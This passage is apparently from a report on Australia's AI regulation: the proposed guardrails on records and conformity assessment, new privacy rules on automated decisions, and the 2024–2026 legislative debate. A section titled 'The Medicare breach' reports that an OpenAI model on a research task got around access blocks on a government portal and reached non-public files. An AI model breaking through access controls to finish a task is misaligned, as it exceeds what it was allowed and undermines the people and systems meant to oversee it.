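Everything on the list describes the system as a whole, not what it did in a particular case, such as the applicant's score, her place in the ranking or the version of the tool that produced them. The department cited Article 12 of the EU AI Act as its model, but Article 12 covers automatic logs of events while a system is running, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Australian list is closer to the technical documentation in Article 11. A regulator might have read the deployer's duty to include logs. Otherwise, the supermarket could have fully complied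 with guardrail 9 and still been unable to work out why it rejected the applicant.

Records can also disappear when an organisation replaces a system. The Human Technology Institute wanted an extra guardrail requiring a plan for retiring systems, which would have preserved information about the system while deleting personal data where appropriate.

The department accepted that record-keeping can be a major burden, especially for small and medium-sized firms. It asked how to reduce that burden and suggested less detailed documentation for such firms, as in the EU. The Human Technology Institute recommended practical guidance and targeted support from a properly funded regulator or industry body. Support has an advantage over less detailed records, because a developer's size is a poor guide to how many people its product affects. If the software company had ten employees and sold its tool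 to twenty large employers, less detailed documentation would have left job applicants at all twenty worse off.

Guardrail 9 would also have required any organisation training a large, state-of-the-art GPAI model with potentially dangerous emergent capabilities to disclose its training runs to the Australian Government. The department argued that a model's capability and the computing power used to train it can be significant predictors of risk, and that the duty was consistent with the US executive order on AI then in force. That order generally set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. Guardrail 9 gave no figure, and it is hard to see how a developer could have known before training whether dangerous capabilities would emerge. The department also did not specify whether the duty covered models trained overseas, where most highly capable models come from.

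### Guardrail 10: conformity assessment

Guardrail 10 would have required a conformity assessment to check that a system met the other guardrails, before it went on the market and periodically afterwards. The assessor would have relied on the records from guardrail 9 and the accountability process from guardrail 1. An organisation that passed would have received a certificate it could show to the public.

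The department was inconsistent about when a system needs a new assessment. According to the main text, one "will be required" if a deployer retrains the system or if changes significantly affect its compliance. Attachment E covers any change that affects compliance, but it says only that a new assessment "may be required", and it doesn't mention periodic checks. The difference between "will" and "may" could have greatly affected the cost of assessing a screening tool that its developer updates every month.

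The department left open whether developers, third parties or public bodies would carry out the assessments. The Human Technology Institute thought self-assessment alone would not be enough for certification. It suggested third-party auditors for most high-risk systems and the relevant regulator for those with very high risks. The institute also wanted the law to reduce the liability of organisations that had demonstrated compliance, and government purchasers to favour them. This made independence more important, because companies that certified themselves could qualify themselves for both benefits.

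The main request from industry, made by the AIIA, was to align assessments with those of the EU and Canada, with ISO/IEC 42001 and with the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so that companies would not have to repeat the work in each market. The AIIA also listed third-party audits among its concerns. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, developers of recruitment software assess their own systems, so Australia could not have both matched the EU on CV scanners and required the independent audits that the institute wanted.

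Auditors were also in short supply. The department acknowledged that it might need different arrangements in the short and long term, depending on who had the expertise. The institute observed that no industry in Australia had a mature capacity to audit AI and that no single method was accepted anywhere. The shortage was a problem especially for the institute's own proposal, because independent assessment of most high-risk systems would have needed the most auditors.

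The institute cited New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, as a warning. The law requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, but the institute pointed to studies and reports that companies had sidestepped the requirements and failed to publish audits with poor results. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and in practice employers decide whether their tools qualify. The Australian proposal had a similar weakness, because an organisation that classified its own system as low-risk would never have reached the conformity assessment in guardrail 10.

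### The voluntary standard's tenth guardrail

The Voluntary AI Safety Standard had no conformity assessment. Its tenth guardrail covered consulting affected people, with particular attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness. The Human Technology Institute described this stakeholder engagement as the only significant difference between the two lists. The missing assessment also mattered, at least to a business that adopted the voluntary standard to prepare for the mandatory one, because it would have done most of the preparation but still faced the cost of certification.

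The voluntary and mandatory versions of guardrail 10 would have caught different mistakes. If the supermarket had followed the voluntary standard and talked to parents returning to work, it might have learned about the problem with career breaks before it used the tool. An assessor working from the software company's records would have found the problem only if someone had tested for it. The institute pointed out that consultation would not be a new burden, because Australian employers already have to consult staff about major workplace changes. That duty does not cover job applicants, who are not yet staff.

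### The privacy rules starting on 10 December 2026

One duty in guardrail 6 has a partial counterpart in law. The department had noted in 2024 that the duty to disclose AI-informed decisions overlapped with planned changes to the Privacy Act. Parliament made those changes in the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024, and the rules on automated decisions start on 10 December 2026. They apply when three conditions hold:

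- an organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it;
- the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests;
- the program uses personal information about that person.

The organisation must then state in its privacy policy the kinds of personal information such programs use, which kinds of decisions they make alone and which they contribute to. According to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's guidelines, *APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025), the rules cover decisions made from that date even if the organisation set up the program earlier.

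The rules cover more technology than the guardrails would have. The OAIC's May 2026 issues paper, *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)*, gives the example of a spreadsheet formula that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline. The rules apply if the score is a key factor in the order in which staff respond, but not if the formula only works out a caller's age. However, the rules cover fewer organisations, because the Privacy Act generally exempts businesses with an annual turnover of $3 million or less.

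The supermarket would have to comply, because the OAIC lists buying another company's AI system to screen and rank job applications as an example of arranging for a program to make a decision. A company that develops and hosts software without using it to make its own decisions may fall outside the rules. The OAIC announced its final guidance on 30 September in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). The law firm HopgoodGanim Lawyers explains in *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* that human sign-off does not automatically exempt an organisation, and that a recruiter using such software may need to disclose that the software draws on applicants' qualifications, employment history and interview responses. It adds that organisations generally do not have to reveal source code or exactly how an algorithm works.

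This gives the applicant much less than guardrails 6 and 7 would have. She would have to find and read the supermarket's privacy policy, which would tell her only about applicants in general. The OAIC notes that the rules create no duty to notify her and no right to request information or contest the decision. It contrasts them with a Western Australian law that took effect on 1 July 2026. Organisations covered by that law must notify people of significant automated decisions, explain on request how they use automation and let people ask for human intervention.

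Some people may not know there was a decision to look up. The OAIC gave respondents the hypothetical example of a job site that shows an engineering vacancy mainly to men, so that a qualified woman never sees it, and asked whether not showing her the advertisement should count as a "decision".

The law firm JWS (2025) wrote that the OAIC would be able to issue infringement and compliance notices to organisations whose privacy policies fall short of the new rules, and the OAIC (2026) announced on 3 December that it had used those powers for the first time. But an earlier review suggests that people may not learn much from publication duties alone. In October 2025 the OAIC looked at 23 government agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions, all of which already had to publish information about how they operate. Only 17 per cent disclosed that they used automation in decision-making.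 For 74 per cent, the OAIC could not tell from public sources whether they used it, and some may not have.

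## The dispute over a law, and what followed (October 2024 to December 2026)

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources explained in its proposals paper what the guardrails would require, but did not settle how they would become law. It asked respondents to choose among three options. The government could amend existing laws sector by sector, pass a framework law for other laws to refer to, or pass an AI Act with its own regulator.

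### Three ways to make the guardrails binding

Under the sector-by-sector option, each agency would have reviewed the laws it administers and added guardrails where they were missing. The UK under Rishi Sunak had taken a similar approach, asking existing regulators to apply five shared principles. The department saw advantages in this option because businesses and regulators already know these laws, a firm working in a single sector would face little duplication, and the government could learn as it went. But regulators might define AI differently or give it low priority, a firm working across several sectors would have to follow several sets of rules, and agencies could add pre-release duties only where a law already allows them, as therapeutic goods law does.

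That last limit would have mattered in the previous section's recruitment example. Workplace and discrimination law bind the supermarket as an employer, but they apply much less to the software company that built the CV-screening tool. Guardrails 3, 4 and 8 assign most of the work to developers, so amending employment law alone might not have covered the organisation best placed to fix the tool.

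A framework law would have put the definitions, the high-risk threshold and the guardrails into one statute. Its provisions would have taken effect only when another law "activated" them by referring to them, and the existing regulator would then have enforced them with its existing penalties. The department expected this to give Australia one set of terms, make it harder for companies to exploit differences between laws, and ease alignment with other countries. However, a framework law would have applied only as far as the laws that referred to it, so it might still not have covered developers. Many agencies would also have had to amend their laws at about the same time.

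An AI Act would have created duties enforceable in their own right. An independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would have overseen them. The Act would have applied directly to developers, made enforcement consistent and built up expertise in one place. The department listed three drawbacks: overlap with existing laws, harder coordination between regulators, and the time and money to set up the new regime. To limit the overlap, it suggested that a sector's own law should prevail wherever it met or exceeded the Act's standard. Canada's bill excluded AI in medical devices for this reason.

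The department did not formally recommend an option or estimate the cost of any. But it leaned towards new legislation in its analysis, because it conceded that the sector-by-sector option might need parts of the other two before pre-release duties could cover the whole economy.

### The case for and against an AI Act

Science and Technology Australia and the researchers Angus, Bailo and colleagues wanted an AI Act. Unions were among the most persistent supporters. According to FST's *FSU backs Senate Committee’s key AI enforcement recommendations*, the Finance Sector Union backed dedicated economy-wide legislation in 2024. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) has wanted legal protections and a regulator with real powers since 2024, and by September 2026 its secretary was going further. Donnelly (2026), in *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control*, called for a licensing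 regime.

The best argument for an Act builds on the department's case for acting before harm occurs. No sector regulator has a reason to examine a hiring tool before an employer buys it, and a developer's duties would apply even if a rejected applicant never found out that software had ranked her.

Technology and business groups had mostly preferred changes to existing laws since the 2023 consultation, although the Australian Information Industry Association initially urged the government to enact the guardrails quickly. The case for changing existing laws is strongest where the harm has little to do with AI itself. If one employer screens out mothers with a language model and another does it with a spreadsheet formula, discrimination law covers both. An AI Act would add testing, records and certification for the first employer only, and might push employers towards cruder tools that are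 no fairer. On this view, if existing law has a gap, Parliament should close it for every technology.

This argument is good on which conduct should be unlawful but less convincing on how to detect it, because a language model's reasons for a ranking are harder to read than a spreadsheet formula. Technology-neutral rules can address that problem too. The new privacy rules on automated decisions, which also cover spreadsheets, are an example, but they require far less than the guardrails would have.

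### Parliament's committees and Husic's departure

The Senate had set up a Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence in March 2024, chaired by the Labor senator Tony Sheldon. It delivered its final report on 26 November, according to *Increased AI regulation?*, a law firm commentary by Burrett, Gordon and colleagues (2024). The first recommendation in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) was an AI Act in line with the department's third option. The committee also wanted to define high-risk AI by principles and a non-exhaustive list of uses, with general-purpose models, such as large language models, explicitly on that list. This would have settled much of the earlier argument over scope in favour of the broader reading.

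The committee was divided. In *Dissenting report*, Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds accused the government of neglecting the threats from AI, but wanted any framework to protect security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without hindering jobs and productivity. In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, the independent senator Pocock (2024) urged the government to introduce guardrails legislation in the next sitting period, but it did not do so.

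A House of Representatives committee added its support in early 2025. IDM's *AI in the Workplace* reported that the committee recommended classifying AI used in employment decisions as high-risk, with mandatory guardrails for its development and use. The committee also wanted to ban AI from making final decisions without human oversight, especially in human resources. That ban would be stricter than guardrail 5, which would have allowed a person to review some decisions afterwards.

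Labor won a second term in May 2025, but Husic lost his place in cabinet because his faction had more ministers than its quota allowed. AI policy does not seem to have been the reason. Tim Ayres took over the industry portfolio. Husic continued to argue for legislation from the backbench, and by August 2025 he was publicly calling for an economy-wide AI Act, one of the three options he had put out for comment as minister.

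### The Productivity Commission and the National AI Plan

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, gave the advice that did most to change the direction of policy. Its August 2025 interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, recommended pausing work on the mandatory guardrails until the government had finished reviewing where existing laws fell short. The commission wanted AI-specific rules only where existing laws could not be adapted and technology-neutral rules were not feasible. It estimated that AI could add more than $116 billion to the economy over a decade, and worried that poorly designed regulation would put some of this at risk.

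The estimate does not measure how much the guardrails would have reduced the gain. Husic had used a similar figure to argue for rules, and neither side had measured the effect of regulation. The commission was more convincing when it argued that the government should look for gaps in the law before legislating to fill them. But the reviews the government funded in 2024 covered health care, consumer law and copyright, and were unlikely to reveal much about hiring software.

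Events abroad also made it easier to wait. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, the model for the department's AI Act option, lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. Later that month President Trump revoked the US executive order that the department had cited for the disclosure of training runs. Most of the EU's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for listed uses, such as recruitment, to as late as December 2027. The department had argued that matching other jurisdictions would keep compliance costs down. By the end of 2025 there was much less foreign regulation to match, though this did not weaken the case for protecting people in Australia.

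In October 2025 the National AI Centre also changed the voluntary guidance. Its *Guidance for AI Adoption* condensed the voluntary standard's ten guardrails into six practices covering accountability, impacts, risk, sharing information, testing and monitoring, and human control. A business that had organised its preparations around the ten guardrails no longer had a mandatory version to prepare for, and the current voluntary guidance was structured differently.

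The National AI Plan followed in December 2025 and relied on existing laws. The government would monitor AI and "respond to challenges as they arise", as quoted in Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*. It pledged $29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute, to open in 2026. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the institute would test and monitor AI and give independent advice to existing regulators. The ACTU's assistant secretary, Joseph Mitchell, thought it would help hold technology companies to account. A professor quoted by Canberra Daily said people might not know a company had collected their data, "let alone used [it] to deny you a service". An institute that advises regulators does not replace Guardrail 6, which was meant to deal with this problem.

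The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, sixteen months after the final report. By then the plan had already settled which of the three options the government would take.

### The July 2026 framework

The government returned to binding rules in July 2026, though at first mainly for purposes other than those of the guardrails. In a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced Australian Standards for AI. The Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* says they build on the government's March expectations for data centres. A new Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department would design the standards and turn them into law. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* mentions mandatory energy and water standards for large data centres and strong copyright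 protections for Australian creators.

Law firms saw a change of direction. Clayton Utz, in *From Principles to Power Points*, took the speech as a signal that access to the Australian market would come with conditions. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* reported that Albanese wanted artists to control the use of their work in AI training, including its price, and that he called anything less theft. This went well beyond guardrail 3, which did not cover payment.

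The speech drew criticism from Albanese's own party. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) attributes the phrase "doomed to failure" to someone inside Labor, apparently Husic, whom it identifies as a former industry minister. Albanese's argument about investment resembled Husic's from 2024. Albanese told companies that clear rules, faster approvals and a simpler way to verify compliance would make Australia more attractive to them.

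The framework did not bring back general duties for high-risk AI. In the same month, the Australian Government listed separate safety priorities, including a digital duty of care and work on privacy, workplace and consumer law. This approach is closer to the sector-by-sector option of 2024 than to an AI Act. State and territory leaders later discussed the standards with Albanese. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* gives early 2027 as the target for national laws.

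### The Medicare breach

The rules on model safety came after an incident involving a government website. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around blocks on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The model reached both public and non-public files. Albanese said that it obtained no personal details, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the data was aggregated and had since become public. The direct harm was small, but the government was alarmed that a model given an ordinary research task had broken through access controls to complete it.

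The government commissioned a rapid review in September, after OpenAI reported the access. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider requiring AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. Others concerned criminal law, including a possible offence of failing to prevent harm. In accepting them, the government agreed only to consider such an offence. EconoTimes treats these proposals as separate from the duties that Albanese announced on the same day.

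Even if Parliament had enacted all ten guardrails in 2025, OpenAI would not have had to tell the Australian government about the breach. Guardrail 4 would have required OpenAI to test its models for dangerous capabilities, and guardrail 9 would have let authorities ask for its records. Guardrail 8 would have required deployers to report incidents to developers, but no guardrail would have required developers to report them to the government.

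### The frontier standards of November 2026

Albanese announced the new duties on 10 November 2026. They would apply to companies that develop the most technologically advanced models and want to operate in Australia. As EconoTimes lists them, those companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluations;
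- report incidents quickly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- comply with updated standards as the technology changes.

A targeted regulator would enforce the duties and work with the AI Safety Institute. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* places these duties in the planned Australian AI Standards legislation. The government did not set a date for introducing the bill, and it did not publish penalty amounts or an estimate of compliance costs.

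The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) linked the announcement to wider unease about hacking incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and others. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* described it as a response to the Medicare breach. The ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* cited the breach as evidence that these companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves. The ACTU also complained that employers were using AI to cut jobs and intensify work, problems the six duties do not address.

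Penalties will be hard to set. Olivia Shen, an expert on national security and AI quoted in The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026), suggested that the digital duty of care, with fines of up to $109.2 million, might serve as a benchmark. The article contrasts this with EU data protection law, which allows fines of up to four per cent of global revenue. The two maximums are equal for a company with revenue of $2.73 billion:

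$109.2 million ÷ 0.04 = $2.73 billion

For anything larger, the fixed cap is the lighter penalty, and the biggest AI developers could treat it as a cost of doing business. Shen countered that companies can leave a small market like Australia more easily than they can leave the EU.

### What returned from the ten guardrails

The comparison below can only be provisional, because the government has announced the duties in outline and not as a bill.

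| Guardrail proposed in 2024 | Closest duty announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Returns in part: companies publish safety and security frameworks |
| 2. Risk management | Returns for serious model risks |
| 3. Data and security | Security returns; no duty on data quality or provenance |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Returns in part, through independent evaluation |
| 5. Human oversight | Absent |
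| 6. Telling people about AI | Absent |
| 7. Complaints | Absent |
| 8. Information along the supply chain | Absent; incident reports go to the government instead |
| 9. Records | No general duty; training-run disclosure is absent |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Independent evaluation is similar, but there is no certificate |

The November duties are stricter in two respects. Guardrail 10 left open whether developers could assess themselves, while the new standards would require them to admit outside evaluators. The duty to report rapidly to the government is also new. The duty to follow updated standards addresses a common complaint that AI law goes out of date, though companies will want to know who updates the standards and how much notice they will get.

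The larger difference is who has to comply. The 2024 proposal covered developers and deployers of any high-risk system, and possibly every general-purpose model. The November standards cover only frontier developers, and The Queenslander noted that much would depend on which developers the government counts as frontier. In the recruitment example, neither the supermarket nor the software company would have any duties. If the CV-screening tool ran on a frontier model, the model's developer would have to manage serious risks, but the government probably doesn't count a ranking that marks down career breaks as one. The standards also omit all three guardrails that dealt directly with the applicant's position, which covered human oversight, disclosure and complaints.

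Some of this may still be adopted in other forms. The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its final report in November 2026, with more than 40 recommendations. It supported training frontier models in Australia on certain conditions, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. Dynamic Business's *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported that the committee had heard evidence that staff experienced AI as something management imposed on them. The committee wants the government to encourage employers to consult workers before introducing AI tools. That is weaker than a legal duty, and it would not help job applicants.
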